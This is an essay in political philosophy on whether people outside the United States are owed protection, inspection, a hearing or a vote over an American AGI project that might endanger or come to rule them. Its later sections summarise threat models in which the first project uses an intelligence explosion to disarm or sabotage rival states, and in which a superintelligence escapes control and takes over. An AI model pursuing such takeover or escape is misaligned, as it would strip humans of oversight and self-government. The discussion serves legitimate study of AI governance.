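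A cosmopolitan can agree and still ask who sets the limits. Carens thinks the all-affected principle works best once the permissible options are fairly clear and people have to choose among them. His example is refugees. Those who ask for asylum settle more or less where they can afford to travel, while those a government picks for resettlement have almost no choice of country. He thinks a fair system would have to consider how much say to give refugees, because where people live matters so much to them. Similar choices would remain even if an AGI project were safe enough to be permissible. Officials might have to decide which foreign hospitals would get a new system first, or which would lose service during an emergency shutdown. The people who depend on those hospitals would have a good claim to be heard, even though basic rights don't require any single answer.

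In the next chapter of the same collection, Laura Valentini adds a third question to what officials decide and who decides it, which is how they should decide it. If Marc is giving money to charity, he decides where it goes because it is his money. He should decide by looking at what each charity does and how well, and a corrupt charity would be the wrong choice. When a university hires a lecturer, the whole department might vote, or a small committee might choose with outside experts. Valentini thinks either can be right, depending on what would best serve teaching and research there.

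She concludes that no general principle determines who should decide. The fact that a decision affects people usually matters more to how it should be made than to who should make it. For example, a small hiring committee should consider the interests of colleagues who aren't on it, but it doesn't have to give them all a vote. Even the duty to consider people's interests has exceptions. The candidates have more at stake than anyone, but the committee would do its job badly if it hired the one who most needed the money.

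Valentini lists consultation among the ways of deciding well, which blurs the line between treating foreigners humanely and giving them a say. American officials might consult Korean engineers to learn how Korean power stations could fail, not because Koreans have any right to share in the decision. The consultation could look the same from the outside if they did have that right. But the officials could stop once they thought they knew enough, and the Koreans could not insist on a hearing unless they were entitled to one.

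In 2016 Valentini, an Italian then living in Britain, could vote in neither the Brexit referendum nor the American presidential election. She thought the American result mattered more to her, since she could escape Brexit by moving to another European country, as she later did, but couldn't escape a Trump presidency anywhere. Yet her exclusion from the referendum troubled her much more. She says this was partly because Britain could easily have let long-term residents from the European Union vote, whereas letting everyone affected vote for the American president would be unworkable, so the United States can't have wronged her by not doing it. She also felt that Britain had changed the terms on which she had moved there, though she admits that EU members always had the right to leave.

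The teacher's position is closer to Valentini's in the American election. She has an enormous stake in the project, but nobody could organise a fair vote of 8.2 billion people on it soon. On this reasoning, the United States wouldn't wrong her by denying her a vote. But giving her a hearing is already feasible, so the same reasoning doesn't excuse refusing her one. Governments can also change what is feasible by building the institutions they lack.

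Some foreigners could have a stronger claim than the teacher has if the terms they relied on were changed. If the US government persuaded South Korea to rely on American AI instead of developing its own, and promised continued access, it would be unfair to change the arrangement without consulting the people who had relied on it. As with Brexit, the strength of the complaint would depend largely on the original terms, and it would be considerably weaker if the contract let either side withdraw at a month's notice. Only people in countries that had received such a promise would have this claim.

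### Inclusion without equality

In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that foreigners can be owed something between equality and charity. They distinguish weak statists, who hold that people owe one another equality only if they share a state, from strong statists, who hold that people who don't share a state have only humanitarian duties to one another. They count Nagel among the strong statists. A weak statist can still think that the teacher is entitled to more than safety.

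Cohen and Sabel defend norms of inclusion that fall in this gap. Their cases include the International Labour Organization, which sets labour standards, and the World Trade Organization, which administers trade rules. These bodies aren't states and can't tax or jail anybody, but what they do makes a large difference to people's lives. It seems odd to say that they may ignore a garment worker's interests so long as she isn't starving. Inclusion requires such a body to take account of the people its rules affect and to be answerable to them in some form, but not to make them equally rich or give each of them a vote.

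Nagel argues that today's international institutions don't create demands of justice, because they lack a state's authority over their members, and because people who merely cooperate for mutual advantage don't thereby owe one another equality. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants the World Trade Organization to redistribute income, but a weaker one to Cohen and Sabel, who ask for less than equality and can agree that the institutions fall short of being a state.

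An American AGI project isn't an international institution, so inclusion wouldn't apply to it as easily as to the World Trade Organization. The case for inclusion would be much stronger if Washington and its allies created a body to set safety rules for AGI everywhere, or if other countries had no practical choice but to adopt American rules. Koreans, for example, would then live under standards that others had written, and could ask to have their interests represented and to see the reasons for those standards.

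This might tempt the United States not to create such a body. Nagel describes a familiar dilemma in which prosperous countries want more international government, for security and trade among other things, but not the obligations and demands for legitimacy that come with it. He cites the American refusals to join the Kyoto treaty on emissions and the International Criminal Court as examples of resistance to losing sovereignty. A government that kept its AGI project entirely national could avoid the demands of inclusion in the same way, but it would still owe foreigners the humanitarian minimum.

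### Who estimates the risk

A duty not to impose excessive risk depends on an estimate of the risk, and the government running the project would normally make that estimate. In the example, an early launch would save 10 million lives, so officials who count every life equally should launch only if they think this adds less than roughly a 0.12 percent chance of killing everyone. They should wait if their estimate is 2 percent, but launch if it is 0.1 percent, which is an expected loss of 8.2 million lives.

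Nobody can check an estimate of the danger against past AGI launches, because there haven't been any, and experts already disagree widely about how large the danger is. An official who is eager to launch can therefore give Korean lives the same full weight as American ones and still support a launch by settling on a lower estimate.

She could do this without being dishonest. People who have spent years on a project tend to trust it, and fear of a rival gives them another reason to hope it is ready. Anthropic at first judged its models' break-ins too leniently, and later corrected itself. A similar mistake about a risk of extinction might kill everyone before it could be corrected.

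Americans would have to rely on the same estimate. They could at least press Congress to hold hearings or vote for somebody who distrusted the project, although secrecy would make both harder. The teacher would have only the officials' word. John Locke thought people need governments largely because nobody judges fairly in his own case, and no common government exists to judge between Washington and Busan.

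Nagel says that people need institutions for large-scale rescue, but not to avoid violating one another's rights. The claim about rights is true of ordinary violence, since people can tell without an inspector whether they are attacking someone. It is much less true of risk, because a government could sincerely estimate a danger at a twentieth of its real size and so violate the rights of everyone in Busan without realising it.

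Nagel also offers the beginnings of a remedy. He thinks human rights give people a secondary duty to protect those outside their own society from the worst violations, and that such protection is practically impossible on a world scale without institutions for verification and enforcement. He had in mind the kind of abuses that Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch investigate. But if protecting people from their own governments requires verification, protecting them from a foreign government that might kill them by accident seems to require it too.

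A statist can accept this and still deny that foreigners are entitled to a say, because independent inspection doesn't require a share in the decision. An auditor can examine a company's accounts and refuse to approve them without choosing what the company makes. Inspectors could study the project's safety tests, publish their own estimate and report whether it was above an agreed limit. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models, and this doesn't give Britons a vote in the United States. The teacher would get a figure she had some reason to believe, and Americans would still decide what to build and how to use it.

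If the inspectors could only publish their findings, they would embarrass the United States, but officials could ignore them and the country would still be the judge of its own case. If the inspectors could stop a launch, they would have a veto, but the teacher would not. She couldn't give them instructions, and they would have to approve a safe project even if every Korean hated it.

This is a good reply to the demand for a vote, but AGI inspectors would need far more judgement than auditors do. An auditor can compare the accounts with the bank statements. The inspectors would have to predict how a system more capable than any before it would behave outside the tests, and decide how much doubt to tolerate. Two honest teams might produce estimates of 2 percent and 0.1 percent, and in the example the choice of team would determine whether the project went ahead. So whoever appoints the inspectors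 and writes their standard influences the outcome. If Washington does both, it is still judging its own case through people it has picked. If other governments take part, foreigners gain some influence over the project, but only on safety and only through their governments.

The inspectors would also need information that only foreigners can give them, such as which machines in a Busan hospital would fail if the network went down. A statist can treat a Korean engineer who reports this as a witness who improves the estimate but has no power over it. Yet an inspector who threw the report away unread would be doing her job badly. If she read it and rejected it, the best way to catch any mistake of hers would be to tell the engineer why and let him reply. He would then get the hearing that cosmopolitans want for him, because the estimate would be less reliable without it.

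## Whether imposing a risk is a way of governing people

An inspector might listen to a Korean engineer because he improves her estimate, but that doesn't give him a right to be heard. He and a teacher in Busan would have that right by many statists' own standards if the AGI project subjected them to American power. The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people subject to a government's laws or coercion. Statists can use it to exclude the teacher because she lives under Korean law, but it includes her if exposing her to a risk of death is a way of subjecting her to power.

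### What it takes to be subject to a government

In a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (ed. Bowman, 2022), Goodin and Arrhenius work through the possible meanings of "subject". They define the principle as giving a vote on a law to "all and only" the people who would be subject to it. A statist needs the "only", because otherwise the principle would give Americans a say but wouldn't rule one out for Koreans.

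Suppose that being subject to a law means being liable to prosecution for breaking it. The vote would then extend beyond residents, because governments often claim to bind people who live elsewhere. If Sweden made it a crime to run a betting website anywhere in the world, every Australian would be subject to that law and should get a vote on it. An actual example is the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists. On this reading, the teacher already has a claim to a say over part of American counterterrorism law.

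The teacher would have a weaker claim over AGI, for a reason Goodin and Arrhenius illustrate with pollution. A law against polluting a river binds the polluters but not the people who drink the water, so only the polluters would get a vote on it. Defenders of the principle could reply that everyone in the country is subject to the law, since anyone might take up polluting. The victims would then have a vote, but only because they too might pollute. An American law on AGI safety would likewise give a vote to the engineers in California whom it binds but not to the teacher, because it would require nothing of her.

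Other versions replace legal duty with coercion or claimed authority. Under the coercion version, people are subject to a law if they would face the institutions that enforce it. Under the claimed-authority version, it is enough that a government claims to bind them, even if it has no right to. Applied to AGI, this gives a perverse result. If Congress forbade everyone on Earth to build a rival AGI, every Korean would gain a claim to a say over the ban, but no Korean would gain a claim if Congress merely let American labs endanger them all.

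Miller, who also has a chapter in Bowman's volume, thinks critics take subjection too literally. In his view, a government subjects people when its laws, backed by force, shape their lives by protecting some of their options and closing others. A statute that would apply to a Korean only if she took up terrorism hardly shapes her life. If a state's laws do reach too far, Miller thinks the state should stop making them. More generally, he thinks that when the people who decide don't match the people who live with the result, a state could let more people decide, shrink the area in which the decision applies, or take the question off the agenda.

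Nobody can shrink the area a runaway AGI would damage, so the remaining remedies are to include foreigners in the decision or to stop Americans from choosing the most dangerous options. A statist who believes in humane treatment should prefer the second. That would require a rule about which options are too dangerous, and foreigners would have an interest in who writes it.

Miller considers outsiders whom a decision affects, such as people living across the border from a planned nuclear power station. In general, he says, they can demand that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. But he accepts that affected people may sometimes have a claim to be consulted and, in still fewer cases, to a place in the body that decides. He doesn't say which cases, but if any interest is serious enough to justify consultation, the interest in staying alive presumably is.

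### Borders, restaurants and data centres

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that the coercion version already applies to foreigners. He says democracy requires a state to justify its coercion to everyone it coerces, by letting them take part in the political process behind it. Since border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, he concludes that foreigners should have a part in deciding border policy, or at least in deciding who controls it. He deliberately avoids the broader all-affected principle to show that the coercion principle is enough.

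Abizadeh's argument depends on a distinction between coercing someone successfully and subjecting them to coercion. A prisoner who likes prison and never thinks of leaving is still subject to the guards' coercion. Similarly, he counts a Zambian who has never wanted to visit the United States as subject to its border controls, because American agents stand ready to use force if she tries to enter. Like Blake, he thinks coercion needs justifying because it invades people's autonomy, even if it leaves them plenty of good options. He would give more influence to people with more at stake, so a refugee would have a bigger say than a tourist, and citizens perhaps the biggest.

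Miller's reply, *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), distinguishes coercion from prevention. Coercion makes a person do a particular thing, while prevention closes one option and leaves the rest open. If Jane tells Peter she will join him for dinner at any restaurant except a certain Thai one, his evening is slightly worse, but he still runs his own life. Miller thinks a border usually does no more than this to a migrant who has other decent options. He accepts, however, that prevention invades a person's autonomy when it leaves them without an adequate range of options.

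Abizadeh replies that a threat can be coercive even if it rules out only one option. Suppose Jane threatens to kill Peter if he goes to the Thai restaurant. She is clearly coercing him, even though he can eat anywhere else in town. The law against murder also rules out one option and leaves the others open. If preventive laws like this one don't coerce people, much of the criminal code needs no democratic justification, and a democrat would find that hard to accept.

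Abizadeh has the stronger argument in this exchange. Even James, who rejects Abizadeh's conclusion in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, finds the answer convincing. James objects instead to the claim that all foreigners are *subject to* the coercion. He lives in a town with a maximum-security prison and often cycles past it. The guards have no power over him unless a court sends him to prison or he applies to visit. By the same reasoning, American border controls don't subject a Zambian to anything until she takes steps to go there.

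None of these philosophers was discussing AGI. Abizadeh thinks that every foreigner is subject to American border coercion, but his argument doesn't directly show that the project coerces the teacher. For him, a coercive act is an intentional act whose normal effect is to deprive someone of an option in advance, typically by physical force. Building AGI doesn't normally do that to anyone in Busan. No guard blocks the teacher's way, and if the system killed her, it would presumably be an accident.

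Abizadeh does have an indirect argument. Suppose a teacher abroad concludes that the project is likely to kill her and considers breaking into an American data centre's network to stop it. The American government threatens her with prison if she tries. On Abizadeh's view, she is subject to that threat even if she would never carry out the plan, and so has a claim to a say over the law behind it. That would be a strange claim to make against a general law on hacking, which also protects hospitals. But when the law protects a project that endangers her, the government is using force to make her put up with the danger. This resembles the second wrong a man does if he fires a rifle through a stranger's house and then threatens to shoot anyone who comes to take the rifle away.

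Miller could reply that the law removes only the option of sabotage, and James that the teacher isn't subject to it until she starts planning. Those are good replies about the law on hacking, but Miller's own exception gives her a better argument about the project itself. His defence of borders depends on the migrant having other decent options, at home or in some third country. Someone whom AGI kills has no options, and the teacher can't go anywhere to avoid the danger. The argument still needs a reason to think that she has lost something *now*, while the danger is only a possibility, because she will still have all her options if the project goes well.

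### Prohibit it, pay for it, or prove that it helps

Philosophers who write about risk have tried to explain what is wrong with endangering someone who never comes to harm. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked how small a chance of violating a person's rights can be and still violate them. He thought the threshold might be lower for worse harms, but he found no principled way to set it.

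He considered several rules for dangerous acts. A society could prohibit them, allow them if the person responsible pays whoever gets hurt, or allow them if that person pays everyone exposed, hurt or not. Paying victims afterwards is often enough for a broken window. It doesn't work for deaths, since nobody can pay the dead, and it does nothing for people who lived in fear but weren't hurt. The person responsible may also not have the money.

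An AGI project has all of these problems in an extreme form. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay. Paying people in advance would be possible in principle, but even $100 for each person outside the United States would cost about $790 billion, and few people would accept $100 for a serious chance of death. Nozick's reasoning therefore seems to favor prohibiting a serious risk of extinction. He thought that people who prohibit a risky act must sometimes compensate the person they restrain. For example, they may stop an epileptic from driving, but they must make up for what he loses because driving is a normal part of life. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers. Building AGI is not a normal part of anybody's life, but Americans who hoped that it would cure them might feel they were more like the epileptic.

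This gives the teacher protection or money, but no share in the decision. If an act is dangerous enough to prohibit, Nozick also allows people to enforce the prohibition themselves when no government does it for them. Countries have no common government, so his view might permit South Korea to stop a reckless American project by force. Statists would like that even less than giving foreigners a hearing in Washington, which would be a much smaller concession.

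The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts with a right not to be exposed to risk, then looks for exceptions. According to *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022), he thinks exposure is acceptable if and only if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Ordinary traffic can pass this test. Other drivers put the teacher in danger on her way to school, but she also gets to use the roads, and the shops she visits get their deliveries.

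An American AGI project would have more trouble passing this test, because she doesn't expose Americans to any comparable risk and may get little in return. It might pass if it gave Koreans medicines that saved many more lives than it put at risk. Officials could arrange that without asking her anything, so the test on its own supports protection and a share of the benefits rather than a say. But they would have to know what counts as an advantage to her, and she might value her job or her country's independence more than they assumed. If the project gave her nothing, it would fail the test even if the rest of the world had voted for it.

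### Traps on every path

John Oberdiek, an American philosopher of law, offers the missing reason to think that people lose something when others put them at risk, even before any harm occurs. He compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in somebody's way. Even if a walker never steps on a trap, she has lost the paths where the traps lie as safe options. An autonomous life requires enough safe options to choose from, so whoever laid the traps has set back her autonomy. Combined with Miller's exception for people left with too few options, this would give the teacher a complaint that a statist has to take seriously.

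Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* disputes that such risks are themselves harms. If the evidence is misleading and there are no traps, the walker could have taken any path she liked. With AGI, nobody knows whether the traps exist, so the teacher can't be sure she has lost anything.

The comparison also fits AGI awkwardly because a trap on one path gives the walker a reason to take another, while a risk of extinction is the same whether the teacher goes to work, emigrates or stays in bed. She has lost either all of her safe options or none, depending on how much risk an option can carry and still count as safe. It seems natural to say that she has lost none at a risk of one in a billion but all of them at 2 percent, since nobody would call a street safe if it killed one in fifty of the people who walked down it.

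The remedy for lost options is to restore them by removing all or most of the traps, which is again a form of protection. But Oberdiek also says that people who impose serious risks claim an authority over others' lives that isn't theirs. Only the teacher's consent would cure that wrong, because even with better safeguards the officials would still be making a decision that belongs to her. This part of his argument therefore supports more than a say, perhaps even a veto.

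### At someone else's mercy

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of Google's experimental self-driving cars, threw rocks at them and waved guns. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His mother complained that nobody had asked "if we wanted to be part of their beta test". Companies had moved their tests to Arizona because California had stricter rules.

Maheshwari and Nyholm want to explain why the boy's family had a complaint even though he was unhurt. They draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which a person is unfree if she lives at someone else's mercy, however well that person behaves. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The master could change his mind at any time, so the man has to watch his moods and keep him pleased. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk can put people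 in a similar position. This happens when those who impose the risk have power over other people's safety, and those people can't leave without serious hardship and have no control over how the power is used.

The paper deals mainly with individuals, though it is also meant to cover institutions. The teacher's case seems to fit. Officials in Washington could decide how much danger she lives with, and she could neither leave nor stop them. American courts and voters would restrain those officials. But on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, which Maheshwari and Nyholm rely on, people are still dominated by a power unless they share control of it themselves, and Koreans wouldn't.

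Money wouldn't solve this problem, because a well-paid slave still has an owner. Maheshwari and Nyholm favour institutions that check the power and give the people at risk a role in decisions, so that they can object, make proposals and hold the decision-makers to account. They leave the details open. Of these accounts of risk, theirs leads most directly to a say. The role they describe is close to the fourth rung of the ladder, a hearing that officials must answer.

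It is less clearly an argument for a vote. People in Chandler could vote for the officials who made Arizona's rules so loose, but no one consulted them about the cars. Inspectors who could stop an unsafe project would also check Washington's power. But the teacher's safety would then depend on the inspectors' goodwill unless she could challenge their decisions, so by Pettit's test she would need at least some way to do so.

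Miller defends the all-subjected principle because people subject to a government risk domination, and being able to speak and vote gives them some protection. If that is why subjects should have a say, the reason seems to apply to people who receive no orders as well, because a person can be at a government's mercy without ever being told to do anything.

Statists can avoid this conclusion by following Goodin and Arrhenius, who trace the principle to the idea, familiar from Rousseau and Kant, that free people must give laws to themselves. On that view, those who have to obey a rule should help to write it, and since the project makes no rules for Koreans, it doesn't govern them. This position is coherent and captures a real difference between endangering people and ruling them, but it fits the case of the polluted river poorly. Almost everyone thinks that the people who drink the water should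 have a say over the law on pollution, and not because they might break it. Their vulnerability explains their claim much better than obedience does, and the teacher is vulnerable too.

### Eight billion passengers

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares AI developers to a taxi driver. The driver sees a bridge starting to lift and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström points out that this driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, had asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

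Häggström was worried about the whole series of models, so the fact that OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors without causing human extinction doesn't show he was wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2 percent risk of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying a figure like that to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would be more likely than not to have died out by the 35th. People who agreed to one release wouldn't have agreed to the rest by doing so.

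Häggström asks for collective consent rather than a right for each person to refuse. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient can refuse an operation. If everyone on Earth could refuse a large engineering project, none would ever be built, and much of the technological progress that made people richer would have been impossible. Hansson has argued that anything weaker than a right to opt out shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström therefore rejects the medical model and proposes seeking consent through elections in which a well-informed public votes with AI risk as the central campaign issue.

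He doesn't say who should vote in these elections. He calls the lack of consent an injustice against "all of us", but elections take place within countries. If Americans held the election he describes and voted to go ahead, about 96 percent of the people at risk would still have had no vote. The teacher could be like a passenger whose driver consulted only the people in the front seat. To include her, other countries would have to hold their own elections and their governments reach an agreement, or somebody would have to create a body in which they could decide together.

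### Why the roads can stay open

The obvious objection is that everyone imposes risks on everyone else. A driver might kill a pedestrian, a power station might explode, and a badly thrown frisbee might blind somebody. If people had to consent to every such risk, nobody could do much. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Rights theorists can respond that only risks above some threshold violate rights, or they can allow risky acts but require compensation. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) finds serious practical problems with both responses, and concludes that the objection seems fatal unless somebody can explain where the threshold lies.

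Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that driving may involve a little domination, but think its benefits usually outweigh it. A supporter of AGI can make the same argument for a technology that might cure cancer, so the teacher needs to identify a relevant difference between AGI and driving.

The most obvious reason to treat AGI more strictly than cars is the scale of the danger, but that depends on the estimate of the danger. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. A 2 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 164 million expected deaths, more than a century of road deaths at that rate. A chance of one in 10,000 amounts to 820,000, fewer than die on the roads in a year. If the danger from AGI were that small, the number of expected deaths wouldn't justify stricter treatment.

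Irreversibility is a better candidate, because it doesn't depend so heavily on the number. When a road proves dangerous, people can add a traffic light, and countries have made driving much safer by learning from crashes. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so people can only have a say beforehand.

The kind of risk may also matter. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, suggests that the puzzles about risk come partly from thinking only about probability, when risk also has to do with what would normally happen. If a careful driver hits someone, something has gone wrong that calls for an explanation, such as ice or a burst tyre, whereas a death in Russian roulette needs no special explanation. This may help explain why careful driving seems acceptable and roulette doesn't, even with an enormous number of empty chambers. On this view,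 much would depend on whether the builders of AGI understood it well enough for a catastrophe to be a surprise. If they launched a system whose aims they couldn't check, a disaster would be more like a death in roulette.

The lack of an exit also matters, but so does having a say in the rules. A swimmer who thinks her coach takes too many chances can find another coach. The teacher can't escape traffic so easily, and she didn't individually consent to it, but she has a part in deciding the rules. Koreans elect the politicians who set speed limits in Busan, and if she thinks the street outside her school is too dangerous, she can take it up with the city. She has no such part in decisions about an American AGI project.

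If South Korea builds a reactor near Busan, a resident can vote against the government that approved it. If another country builds one just across the water, she can't, but people tend to think she should at least be consulted. An AGI project would put everyone outside the country running it in the same position.

The objection from driving is therefore a good objection to a veto but not to a hearing, because a duty to listen to people and answer them doesn't let any one of them stop the project. Cities regularly hold hearings about new roads without preventing people from driving.

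## What changes if the project could come to rule foreigners

Many statists would deny a teacher in Busan a say over an American AGI project, even one that could endanger her, because the United States doesn't govern her as a city governs the people who attend its hearing on a new road. But a powerful enough project might give the United States a decisive advantage over all other states. Officials in Washington could then tell South Korea's government what to do and punish it for refusing, and the usual statist reason for leaving her out would no longer apply.

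### How a lead could turn into rule

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, explains how the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. It assumes that engineers can make AGI do what its builders want. Someone must then write the principles the AGI follows and decide what it does when those principles are unclear. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, and therefore control over any systems the AGI goes on to build.

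The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. If this went far enough before anyone caught up, only the project would have superintelligence. Forethought speculates that the project might then automate over 99 percent of the economy, build an army very quickly and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. It might not need force if it could outmanoeuvre other governments, and it could use sabotage or persuasion to stop them from building their own superintelligence. The project would then decide how much power to give back to other countries.

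According to Forethought, whether a project could end up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, how much of it the project can achieve without outside help, and who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government starts with far more force and could take the company over. No higher authority could do that to the US government. Other countries could still threaten war, or withhold chipmaking equipment, until Washington shared the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

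Many AI researchers expect advanced AI to make technology progress much faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts about what would happen once AI outperformed people at most tasks. More than half saw at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of that point. But fast progress doesn't give one country power over the rest if the others progress just as fast.

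### Why it may never happen

The first possibility on Forethought's list is "Not much". AI progress may hit bottlenecks, competitors may soon catch up, and governments may adjust without much trouble. Forethought describes the note as a work in progress and its recommendations as weakly held.

The need for physical production could slow a takeover. A model might design a better missile interceptor in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to buy the materials, build the factory and test the result. Rivals could also steal the leader's work. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger of a takeover seriously, report the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

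Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. The attacker would also have to succeed almost everywhere at once. If it had an independent 95 percent chance of finding each of 20 submarines, it would have only about a 36 percent chance of finding them all, and a single missed submarine could destroy several cities.

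AGI might spread power instead of concentrating it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert essays from Perry World House, considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. The second outcome would be dangerous, but it wouldn't leave one government in charge. Another Perry World House essay, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, mocks predictions of an overwhelming military advantage and calls one popular scenario "a speculative smorgasbord of national security concerns". Its mockery doesn't refute these predictions, but they do rest on a long chain of guesses about a technology that nobody has built.

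The project could also fail to rule because it lost control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself become the ruler. A commenter on *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a copy of Forethought's note on another site, thought AGI would lead to an AI takeover even if it obeyed people at first. In that case, the teacher couldn't claim a say as a subject of American rule, because Americans wouldn't be ruling anybody. She would be left with her complaint that they had put her in danger.

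These doubts make a world government run from Washington seem unlikely to come about easily, but some of the obstacles protect the teacher less than they protect people in China or Russia. The United States wouldn't have to disarm China to dominate South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons. It is already far stronger than South Korea but doesn't rule it, partly because ruling a foreign country takes many soldiers and cooperative local officials. An automated army and civil service could greatly reduce the need for both, so a lead well short of a decisive advantage might be enough to put the teacher under American orders.

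### What statists would owe the people they ruled

In a passage Abizadeh quotes, Blake imagines a state telling outsiders "We do not coerce you" and concluding that it doesn't owe them liberal justice. The way the United States used its lead in AGI would determine how much of this it could still truthfully say.

If an American AGI project destroyed every other country's nuclear weapons in one night and then left everyone alone, people in China and Russia would have suffered an attack, but the United States would not be governing them afterwards. Blake's argument concerns ongoing coercion, so it would give them no continuing claim to American justice. If the United States instead forbade anyone abroad to train an advanced model, sent inspectors into foreign data centres and jailed engineers who disobeyed, Korean engineers would live under continuing American coercion. The United States would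 then have to justify the ban to them. If we add the premise that people should have a say in the laws that coerce them, the engineers could claim a say over this ban, though not over American schools.

If the project went further and ran most of the world's economy, it would decide who owned what and on what terms people worked and traded. Under Blake's principle, the United States would then have to justify the distribution of the world's wealth to the poorest people anywhere, as it must now justify American property law to poor Americans. The added premise would also give them a vote. A statist could accept all of this without giving up statism, since one government would then rule everyone.

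Nagel's test is harder to meet, because he also requires a ruler to act in its subjects' name and expect them to obey as a duty. Washington would probably do both, since it would call its ban a law, treat people who broke it as criminals and say it protected humanity. Walton thinks international institutions such as the World Trade Organization already exercise enough authority to meet Nagel's test. If he is right about the WTO, which has no police, then Washington would surely meet the test too by enforcing a ban worldwide with inspectors and prisons.

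But AGI would also make it easier for rulers to use the loophole that Nagel's account leaves for those who claim no authority. Such rulers hardly exist today, largely because governments need people to fight, work and inform for them, and so want their allegiance. A government whose machines did those jobs might not bother to claim anyone's allegiance, so a case that Nagel could once dismiss as imaginary might become real.

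### Power first, legitimacy later

Nagel considered how a world government might come to be just. Near the end of his essay, in a passage quoted by the blog post *Paragraph to ponder* (2009), he observes that in the history of nation-states "sovereignty usually precedes legitimacy" (p. 145). First somebody concentrates power, and then the people under it demand that the ruler consider their interests and give them a greater voice, sometimes by threatening revolution. A conqueror who takes over faces the same demands.

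Nagel expected the world to follow a similar path. Ella (2023), in *Nagel's Theory of an Illegitimate Global Power Regime*, quotes his explanation that unjust regimes come first because they "create the centralized power that can then be contested" (p. 146). The first global institutions with real power would have to suit the strongest states, so they would probably be unjust. Nagel concluded that global justice may come only through such institutions, which people could later reform (p. 147).

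Many states plausibly developed this way, but they did so because rulers needed the people they ruled. English kings called parliaments largely because they wanted money for their wars, and members could withhold it until the king dealt with their complaints. Workers could strike and soldiers could refuse to fire. A project that had automated its economy and its army would need no taxes, labour or soldiers from Busan, and a general strike there would do it very little harm.

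Ella, a student writing about Nagel's essay on a course blog, points out that the American colonists defeated Britain with help from France, Spain and the Netherlands, and asks who would help poor countries against a global regime that served all the rich ones. She also worries that rebels would break the world up into separate states again. A reader replied that the French Revolution is a better comparison, since the French took over their own state and didn't leave a larger one. That answers the second worry, but the French revolutionaries also relied on soldiers who changed sides, and an automated army might never do that.

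The statist position therefore gives the teacher a claim to a say only when it is too late to enforce it. While other countries can still bargain with Washington, she has no claim, because nobody in Washington rules her. Once somebody does, nobody can make Washington honour her claim. People may also fail to recognise the change when it happens. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise only in hindsight that an AI has become powerful enough to dominate other countries.

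A statist could say that this is bad luck for her but no objection to the theory. Enslaved people had a right to freedom even when they could not enforce it, and a theory of justice doesn't have to guarantee that the powerful will obey it. That is true, but a claim that doesn't exist yet can still affect what people should do now. A factory's builder must put in fire exits before hiring anyone, because the future workers will have a right to a safe way out, and it will be too late to add one during a fire. Likewise, if the project may come to rule the teacher, its builders have a duty now to make sure she could hold them to account.

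That duty doesn't by itself give her a say while they are building, just as future factory workers needn't help design the exits. But a factory owner has to follow a building code and answer to an inspector, while the builders of a possible world government would set their own rules.

### Waiting until there is something to contest

The reply closest to Nagel's own view is to wait until the power exists. On this view, the United States shouldn't have to share control of its project with 8 billion people because of a kind of power that may never appear. If it does appear, foreigners can claim a say over it then, and Americans who believe in democracy may well support them. Waiting is sensible for most new technologies. Similarly, people harmed by a trade rule can campaign to change it, and the injustice in the meantime is real but limited.

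With AGI, waiting could make the injustice permanent. American supporters might not be able to help, because officials with a decisive advantage would have less need of American workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and might stop listening to American voters as well as Korean ones. Waiting is safe only if the project stays weak enough for someone to restrain it, and in that case it wouldn't be a world government.

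Other governments might also refuse to wait. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They see reasons to doubt this would happen over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so an attack by either on the other's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible intelligence explosion might frighten a government just as much. An assurance that China may object to American rule once it has begun wouldn't reduce that fear.

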